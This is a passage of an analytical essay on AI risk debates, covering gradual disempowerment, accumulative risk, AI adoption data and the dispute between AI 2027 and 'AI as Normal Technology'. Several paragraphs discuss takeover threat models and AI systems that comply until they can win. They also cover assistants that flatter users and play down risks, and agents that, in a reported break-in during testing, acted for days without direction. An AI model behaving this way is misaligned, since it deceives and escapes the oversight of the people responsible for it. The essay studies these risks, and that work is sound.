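Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s, is probably the closest thing to Skynet that anyone has built. It could pass on a launch order if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had stopped responding. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

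The film is therefore partly right about weapons, since machines that recognise people and fly at them exist, and engineers are reducing the operator's role. But it is wrong about who starts the war. Governments order the drones, generals choose where to send them, and officials decide whether to believe a warning. This makes the danger easier to deal with in one respect, because a treaty or a rule about checking intelligence can restrain people but would not have restrained Skynet.

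The comparison with the film can also make officials less cautious. Reynolds (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says that American defence officials have used *The Terminator* to talk about competition with China and Russia, which draws attention away from duller uses of AI in intelligence and targeting. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its rivals' "Terminators" made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". A government that responded by speeding up its own machines would leave its officers less time to recognise a false alarm, as Petrov did.

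## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without an attack

A government that speeds up its weapons to keep pace with its rivals may gradually remove its officers from the process without ever deciding to, through a series of changes that each look necessary at the time. In January 2025, six researchers argued that such competitive pressure could eventually cause people to lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, without an attack or any AI system that seeks power. They called this gradual disempowerment. They consider it a possible existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, because people might never get that influence back.

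Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published a later version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at ICML, a major machine learning conference. They describe two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The other is that institutions can't function without people. A mine owner who cares only about profit still has to pay enough to attract miners, and a king who despises his subjects still needs them as soldiers and taxpayers.

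If AI does the same work for less money, a company that keeps its staff will lose customers to one that replaces them. Armies, ministries and newspapers face similar pressure. The public could lose its influence without anyone intending it, because institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. This could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked and none was misaligned in the way that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

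### The economy, the state and culture

Most people get their income from work, and their spending influences what companies make. If wages disappear, companies will produce more for whoever still has money, including other companies that want chips and electricity for their own AI. Managers may also let software choose suppliers and investments because it is faster.

The state needs taxes, and it needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order, as the Soviet special forces did in 1991.

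Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Until now, ideas have spread only through human minds, so movements that ruined their followers tended to die out. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an otherwise critical post on the Alignment Forum, calls this a great point. AI systems can already write songs, news and political arguments, and they may one day make up much of the audience. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, warned in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that culture could then drift in ways that harm people.

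Normally, people who lose out in one of these systems can turn to another. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for a government that promises to protect them, and citizens whose government ignores them can strike or campaign for public support. Gradual disempowerment would weaken these remedies at about the same time. Companies with few employees could spend their profits lobbying for looser rules on automation. A government that collected little tax from wages could cut school spending, leaving people even less able to compete with AI. And people who spent their evenings talking to AI companions might be harder to organise, and easier to persuade that human officials are too slow to be worth keeping.

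### A state that no longer needs its workers

Suppose an employer spends $60,000 a year on an accounts clerk. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), about a third of the cost of labour goes to the state in tax, or $20,000 here. If an AI agent does the job for $15,000 instead, the employer's profit rises by $45,000. With a 20% tax on profits, the state gets $9,000 of that, plus whatever the AI company pays on its own profit. The state could therefore lose up to $11,000 a year.

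*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* lists several American proposals for taxing AI. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for AI tokens, the small units of text used for billing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic mentioned a 3% levy on revenue from AI models. In the clerk's case, the surcharge would raise $1,500 and the levy $450. To recover the full $11,000, a government would have to tax AI much more heavily, and it would then depend on the companies that paid.

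Now suppose the same change happens across a country with an annual budget of $100 billion:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's work | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| Taxes on AI companies | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| Loss if a tenth of workers strike for a year | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Loss if a company paying a quarter of the AI taxes leaves | $5 billion | $20 billion |

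At first, the finance minister has more to fear from the strikers than from the company. Afterwards, the company's departure would cost ten times as much as the strike, even though everyone can still vote and the constitution hasn't changed. The example also assumes that the AI companies pay their taxes in the country. If they are foreign, the state could lose most of the tax on profits as well as the tax on wages.

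*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources and so depend little on their citizens' work. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent heavily from oil income on public jobs, subsidies and health care. Their citizens still lack the power to replace the government. These two countries therefore illustrate gradual disempowerment better than a poor country would, because they show that people can be comfortable and still have little say.

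Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it is one of the world's most secure democracies. Norwegians had a working democracy long before they found oil in 1969, so voters could decide what to do with the money. Because this order matters, *Token Taxes* argues that governments should pass a tax on AI before they "lose all incentives to do so".

### A slow build-up or one decisive event

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route to catastrophe, called accumulative risk. In this kind of risk, smaller harms gradually weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with decisive risk, in which the catastrophe would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

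She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals launch attacks through household devices such as fridges, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash and riots break out. Governments cannot organise a joint response because each has its own crisis and few people believe official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Without the earlier damage, the world might have recovered from the same attack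 after a few terrible months.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without wiping out humanity. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but an existential catastrophe also has to be permanent, and COVID-19 doesn't illustrate that well because most economies recovered within a few years.

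Ord's definition of existential catastrophe can allow a long build-up, provided there is some point after which recovery is impossible. It seems to exclude Kasirzadeh's accumulative type, because in a passage from *The Precipice* that she quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in total. But her own scenario includes such an event, the cyberattack, and Ord treats climate change as a gradual danger. He also counts as an existential catastrophe a world that its inhabitants dislike but can't coordinate to change, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. People might not notice the point after which recovery is impossible, which in the tax example could be the day a parliament postpones a vote.

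The distinction matters more for prevention. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control of the most advanced AI, like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants separate bodies to watch different parts of society and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for danger building up across many banks.

### How much people have handed over

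Software companies have delegated unusually large amounts of work to AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's main software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

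Both companies sell AI and produced these figures themselves, and they may count code differently. The figures also measure only the share of code that AI writes. An engineer can let AI write all the code and still decide what to build, but one who approves whatever the AI produces has handed over that decision too. Neither company's figure shows how often that happens.

Most American businesses are far behind. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of them whether they have recently used AI. In the survey ending on 4 October 2026, 24.6% said they had, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the results. AI use grew slightly faster than businesses had predicted. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 20% and 23%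 of firms surveyed from December to early May expected to be using AI within six months.

The Bureau's recent figures can't be reliably compared with those from earlier years because it changed its question in November 2025. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in any business function. Reported use jumped when the wording changed, so a chart that joined the two series would exaggerate the growth.

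The average also hides differences between firms. A chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment. Payment data give a much higher figure for adoption. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, based on data from Ramp, a business payments company whose customers may not be typical.

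Using AI does not yet mean depending on it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 people who had been through a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. Of those who used AI, only 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Most (84%) said it had not changed the size of their workforce, while 6% had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added some.

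For now, AI mostly helps employees instead of replacing them, at least outside software. This is evidence against the claim that gradual disempowerment is already far advanced, but weaker evidence about a forecast that depends on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most work. A lasting fall in the share of national income and tax revenue that comes from wages would be a more useful warning sign than the number of firms using AI.

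### Whether owners and voters would keep control

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI did all the work, people would lose their wages but still have income, because they would own the companies and receive the money AI earned as profit. Even if AI systems earned wages for themselves, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax any surplus at more than 50%. Wiblin similarly objected to Duvenaud that people who own and operate all the AIs aren't really losing income.

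However, as the post accepts, most of the profit would go to a small fraction of people. Someone who owns little besides her home would rely on other voters and on politicians to tax the owners, and the worked example suggests that politicians would have less reason to listen to her. Redistribution is therefore a good answer if countries arrange it while governments still need their workers, but it is much less certain after that.

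The post's author expects economic power to become very concentrated, but doubts that everyone would lose it. If alignment works, the author sees little reason for American and Chinese leaders and the heads of a few AI companies to compete so hard that they lose control themselves. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

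That is a strong objection to Kulveit and colleagues' claim about humanity as a whole, but even if it is right, the accounts clerk would still lose influence. Permanent rule by a few hundred people could also be an existential catastrophe. But people in power can quarrel, change their minds or die, so concentrated human power may leave more chance of recovery than a world that no human controls.

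### Whether good advice would be enough

The same post argues that leaders with well-aligned AI would have truthful advisers far smarter than any human. These advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control and help them agree on how to avoid it.

Duvenaud answers that competition would continue even if everyone's AI were perfectly loyal. Suppose the owner of a haulage company asks his AI assistant whether to replace his drivers. He learns from it, correctly, that ordinary people will lose much of their influence if every haulier does so, but that he will be out of business in a year if he alone keeps his drivers. He replaces them despite the warning, because only an agreement or a law could solve the problem.

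According to the post, such agreements would be fairly easy because only a few states and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly. The long and inconclusive talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent.

People may also choose not to hear the warning. One scenario, written to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, has about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their models for customers. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and the minority who want the truth shrinks. Its author found this version more convincing than expected, although it requires AI that is somewhat misaligned.

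The post also challenges the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, since an aligned system might make better ones than "selfish, close-minded, incompetent" humans. But handing over decisions disempowers people when they can no longer take them back. A patient who lets a surgeon operate still controls her treatment, because she can withdraw her consent and find another surgeon.

### Automation, democracy and resistance

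Automation doesn't have to weaken democracy. During the 19th and 20th centuries, machines took over most farm work in rich countries, and many of those countries gave the vote to working men and then to women.

But the farm workers went to factories and offices, where governments needed them, as they did in mass armies. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that people in such demand would have kept or gained influence. This history is reassuring about AI only if AI also leaves plenty of valuable work that people do better, which the two sides dispute.

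Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing societies that slide towards disaster with almost no opposition. He says their scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. The process could also reverse or take different paths. Jedlička expects outcomes to differ between countries, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies.

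These are real omissions, and they make a smooth, worldwide decline less likely. But his two examples had very different results. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites. The writers won restrictions on AI, largely because the studios couldn't make new programmes without writers. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance is most likely to succeed early. Kulveit and colleagues expect a late revolt to face security forces equipped with AI.

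### Whether people could get their influence back

A bad situation that people can eventually reverse is not an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they will lose it permanently. A society is permanently disempowered only if it has lost both its influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

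*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that the slow pace should help people respond. Once the problem had begun, they would understand it much better and could use powerful AI to deal with it. In the most extreme case, everyone would have a strong incentive to act. A sudden takeover would offer no such opportunity, so the essay argues that there is less reason to work on gradual disempowerment now.

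Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies are the usual ways of forcing change on rulers. They work because rulers need people, so they would lose force if rulers could rely on AI instead. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes another obstacle, in which officials come to regard human debate as a waste of time and hand more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making such decisions, until they can still vote but can no longer challenge the system's choices.

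Both are reasons to expect recovery to be hard, but they don't show that it would be impossible. Dictatorships that looked immovable have fallen after decades. A loss of influence that lasted two centuries would be dreadful, but it would not meet Ord's definition. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the loss would be permanent therefore has much less support than their claim that influence could shrink.

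The original paper also suggests that disempowerment could end in extinction, because people need a great deal of land, energy and other resources to flourish. Companies and states run by AI might outbid people for these resources without attacking anyone. Extinction would require the earlier steps to go almost as far as they could, and humanity would survive if even a few people kept enough wealth to feed themselves.

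### Power over society and a person's abilities

Eisikovits also fears a slow loss without an attack, but he is concerned with people's own abilities, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with power over society. Either loss could happen without the other. Someone might read widely, argue well and make up her own mind, yet have no influence over a state funded by taxes from AI. Someone else might let software choose his films, job and friends while living under a government that needs his taxes and that he can help vote out.

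The remedies differ as well. Making pupils write essays in the classroom may protect their ability to think, but it can't change where the state gets its money. A tax on AI companies might preserve the pupils' political influence without making them better at judging how to use it.

The step from delegation to lost ability in *Policy myopia* connects the two dangers. A public that had stopped practising judgement would be slower to notice that it was losing power and worse at demanding it back. It is still a conjecture that delegation would erode judgement, because the deskilling studies tested much narrower skills.

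## "AI as Normal Technology", and the charge that extinction warnings distract

Gradual disempowerment depends on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to remain better at many jobs for at least another 50 years. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*.

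"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly enough for people to learn to manage them. "Normal" therefore does not mean unimportant. The paper leaves out military AI, partly because so much of it is secret.

### From capability to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of job. Most headlines about AI concern invention, but AI's benefits and harms come mainly from the later stages.

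Electricity shows how long those stages can take. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people.

AI also has what the essay calls a capability-reliability gap. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that clue is missing when the doctor hasn't yet noticed the problem. Such faults may appear only in use, so where mistakes can do serious harm, use has to grow slowly. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken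 more than two decades because they had to learn on roads that people were using.

Exam results and user numbers can hide this gap. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests memory of the law more than the ability to advise a client. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

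### Intelligence and power

People who fear superintelligence often picture a scale of intelligence on which humans stand above other animals and a future AI stands far above humans. Narayanan and Kapoor think what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think AI alone should be compared with people using AI. They expect AI alone to do better only in a few areas, such as chess, where human limits matter a great deal.

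Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. They argue that people would lose control only if greater capability gave AI systems power and the systems then used that power against people. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be very hard to keep a superintelligence from gaining power, so the outcome depends entirely on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on denying AI systems power, because a system with no money, passwords or authority couldn't carry out a takeover even if it could plan one.

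Eisikovits's premise about access has the same weakness, because a capable system may obtain power that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer partly by predicting that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, it would be hard for an AI to gain power through persuasion.

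### Keeping control

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against having a person approve every action an AI takes. The approver would soon start approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. The paper favors methods from older branches of engineering, such as audits, alarms, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system only the access its task requires. It predicts that more and more jobs will consist of instructing and supervising AI, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines.

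"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that the market will help keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Its example is self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo leads. Waymo's more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and later closed, and Uber, which had a poor safety record, had to sell its self-driving unit.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning against Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. This argument depends on a bad system misbehaving while it is still weak. The system in the shutdown example, which complies until it can win, would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals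 and use other AI systems to help detect it.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or a ban on releasing models openly. This might be the safest policy if superintelligence is coming, but they argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is already widespread, and that as training gets cheaper, governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. If everybody depended on a few models, one flaw could also affect them all, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

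"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, meaning the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. For example, a model can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email, so the best place to stop fraud is in email filters and browsers. The best place to stop biological weapons is the supply of dangerous materials. The paper also recommends early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help whatever AI turns out to be.

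Some of the other proposals in "AI as Normal Technology", including more open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever appeared. The paper admits this and advises governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which would overturn most of the essay's assumptions about what AI can't do. The reply also disputes six of the essay's claims individually.

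The group says that Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion looks at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. That figure doesn't distinguish a doctor who asks once a month from one who asks about every patient. Hours of use can mislead too, since one important answer takes only a minute. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, but the essay leaves out armed forces.

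On speed limits, it points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars took decades because machines need far more examples, and future machines may need fewer. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles disagreed in the comments. He wrote that learners steer correctly in ways nobody has shown them, so evolution may have supplied much of the skill. If so, how fast people learn is weak evidence of how fast a machine could learn.

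The group responds to the claim that superintelligence is a confused idea by saying that it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. It also sees no reason why people should already have reached the limit of forecasting or persuasion. Forecasting has improved since the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study who was good at it. The group concedes in a footnote that the limit might be exactly where people are now, so neither side has shown much on this point.

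The group agrees that audits and restricted access can control early systems, but doubts that they would contain much more capable ones. It borrows a joke from computer security that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. The group thinks it is wiser to avoid making an enemy of Mossad, which for AI means solving alignment.

The fifth dispute is about speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it may turn out to be zero once more is known. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war, and they object to restricting people's freedom based on probabilities that nobody can ground in evidence. The AI Futures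 Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war are shaky too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. It also notes that in early March 2020 some people considered a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to prepare for.

The COVID-19 example is a good answer to anyone who treats an uncertain risk as no risk. It is a weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty. But they are inconsistent, because they worry about AI eroding social trust, and nobody has a precise model of that either.

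Finally, the group argues that a distant danger is no reason to put off preparation. People now wish that earlier generations had acted on climate change and antibiotic resistance. Even if superintelligence is 50 years away, many people alive today will have to live with it.

### What the two sides agreed

In July 2025, members of both camps attended a workshop where they tried but failed to find firm disagreements about the near future. They wrote up the result with the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

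Much of the agreement depends on the definition of "strong AGI". Both sides use the term for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and so can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that if companies build and deploy it within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed. Three of the *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because an AI would have to learn from long experience in the world.

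Both sides thought AI might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029. An assistant that books correctly 98 times in 100 would do very well on a test, but a travel company with 10,000 customers a day would have 200 bad bookings a day to sort out.

They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also said that AI should not have independent control of critical systems, that outsiders should audit the leading companies, and that it could be catastrophic if a company's AI were improving rapidly in secret.

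### What 2026 has tested

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion has held up well for the average firm. Most American businesses were still not using AI in October 2026. At Anthropic, however, Claude was already writing most of the code, which fits the AI Futures Project's argument that AI companies would be the fastest and most important adopters. The project, which published *AI 2027*, has reported progress at about 65% of the pace in that scenario, which is still much faster than electrification.

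The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view. In the joint text, both sides expected AI short of strong AGI to be mostly a tool and unable to work alone for long, but OpenAI's agents worked together for days without direction. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that risks arise mainly from deploying AI, much less from developing it, but the break-in happened during testing, mostly with an unreleased model. OpenAI also didn't respond to the early signs of trouble as Narayanan and Kapoor imagined the paperclip robot's owners would.

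A defender of the essay could reply that the target's own defences stopped the break-in, as the essay recommends. OpenAI had neglected ordinary precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor call for, such as monitoring. They expect companies to learn from failures like this one, but that works only if the failures stay small for long enough, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

Narayanan and Kapoor have written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively. The joint text predicted that research would speed up before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". METR's redacted study suggests that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project can see this as the start of the process it described. On the view that AI is a normal technology, good tools provide this kind of doubling, and slower work elsewhere, such as testing products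 with customers, will soon hold progress back. That view would have much more trouble explaining a few more doublings.

Persuasion is harder to judge because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was narrow. They objected to earlier experiments in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. By that standard, an AI that raised more for charity than professional fundraisers would be impressive but would not refute them. A fair test would require an AI to try to get people to harm themselves, which few ethics committees would approve. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. METR's time horizons can't show whether one does, because they are based on a 50% success rate.

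### The charge of distraction

Someone can believe that AI may one day be dangerous and still think that people should stop talking about that danger. Eisikovits called catastrophic fears "misdirected". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that forecasts of the distant future are too uncertain to plan around, and that discussing real problems is more constructive than steering the public towards hypothetical ones. Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, adds that talk of hypothetical dangers helps technology companies and lets their executives dominate the debate.

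Critics renewed the charge in September 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes that AI is already doing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and military AI while executives grow rich.

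The charge combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
2. Extinction research takes money and researchers from work on present harms.
3. Legislators who spend time on extinction neglect present harms.
4. Talk of extinction benefits AI companies.

### Experiments on public concern

Only the first claim has had a direct experimental test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read nothing, and the others read five news headlines with opening sentences about extinction, AI's present harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite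 real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

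| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
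| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result from the second experiment fits the charge. People who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, though the adjusted P value narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment didn't reproduce this result, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. A calculation from its unadjusted P value suggests that the true effect is unlikely to be a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

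That is good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out people's other worries. But people can rate every risk as worrying at once, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. The experiments also measured opinions just after a single reading, not after years of coverage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from these experiments that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

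Extinction warnings may not even distract people very effectively. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. This suggests a different objection, that campaigners who focus on extinction lose time they could spend on more effective messages.

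### Money, researchers and legislators' time

In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project estimates that papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the main AI conferences. It adds that Microsoft alone had over 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, compared with perhaps 125 alignment researchers at all companies combined. The figure of 125 is rough, because the group took someone else's projection of 500 alignment researchers worldwide and assumed that a quarter worked for companies.

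These figures make it hard to believe that extinction research has taken over the field, but they don't measure whether it has drawn money or staff from other work. Without that research, there might have been 600 people at Microsoft, or 300. To find out, someone would have to check whether particular funders gave less to work on present harms when they began paying for extinction research. A donor who cares only about extinction might otherwise have given the money to pandemic prevention, in which case the work on bias lost nothing.

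The record on legislation is similar. Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which passed. The AI Futures Project considers the total inflated, but says that most of the bills dealt with bias, privacy and child pornography, and that no law on catastrophic misalignment had passed by mid-2025. That September, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. One law among dozens is weak evidence of distraction. However, counting laws does not measure how much of a legislature's time each bill takes, and a long fight over one bill can take more than several minor ones.

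International summits offer a rough test of the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that governments concentrated on safety in 2023 and 2024 but moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025. If the charge were right, present harms should have gained attention in Paris, but President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. One summit proves little, but this one suggests that enthusiasm for AI distracts from present harms at least as much as fear of extinction does.

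### Whether the warnings help AI companies

Nature's editors argued that if governments believe AI will be all-powerful, they will compete to have it first, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. *AI 2027* describes a similar rivalry. The people who issued the warning might therefore speed up what they fear, even if they are sincere.

Some critics go further. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. He is wrong about where the idea came from, because Bostrom described the paperclip scenario 12 years before OpenAI existed. But the industry did give the idea much of its present audience.

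It is doubtful that the warnings are advertising. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, which summarises an analysis by MIT Technology Review, accepts that companies gain from presenting AI as world-changing but finds it odd to sell a product by warning of catastrophe. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks marketing may be part of the motive for some. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she also accuses companies of "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk", and points out that the people deciding are not the ones who bear most of the danger. These conflicts of interest are a good reason to want outside auditors, but they don't show whether the danger is real.

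Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical version of the charge in their case against nonproliferation. If fear of extinction leads to licences that only the richest companies can obtain, those companies will face less competition, whatever their executives believe. The AI Futures Project answers that most attempts at regulation have tried to protect open-source projects. SB 53 partly supports that answer, because its main duties fall on the largest developers rather than their smaller rivals.

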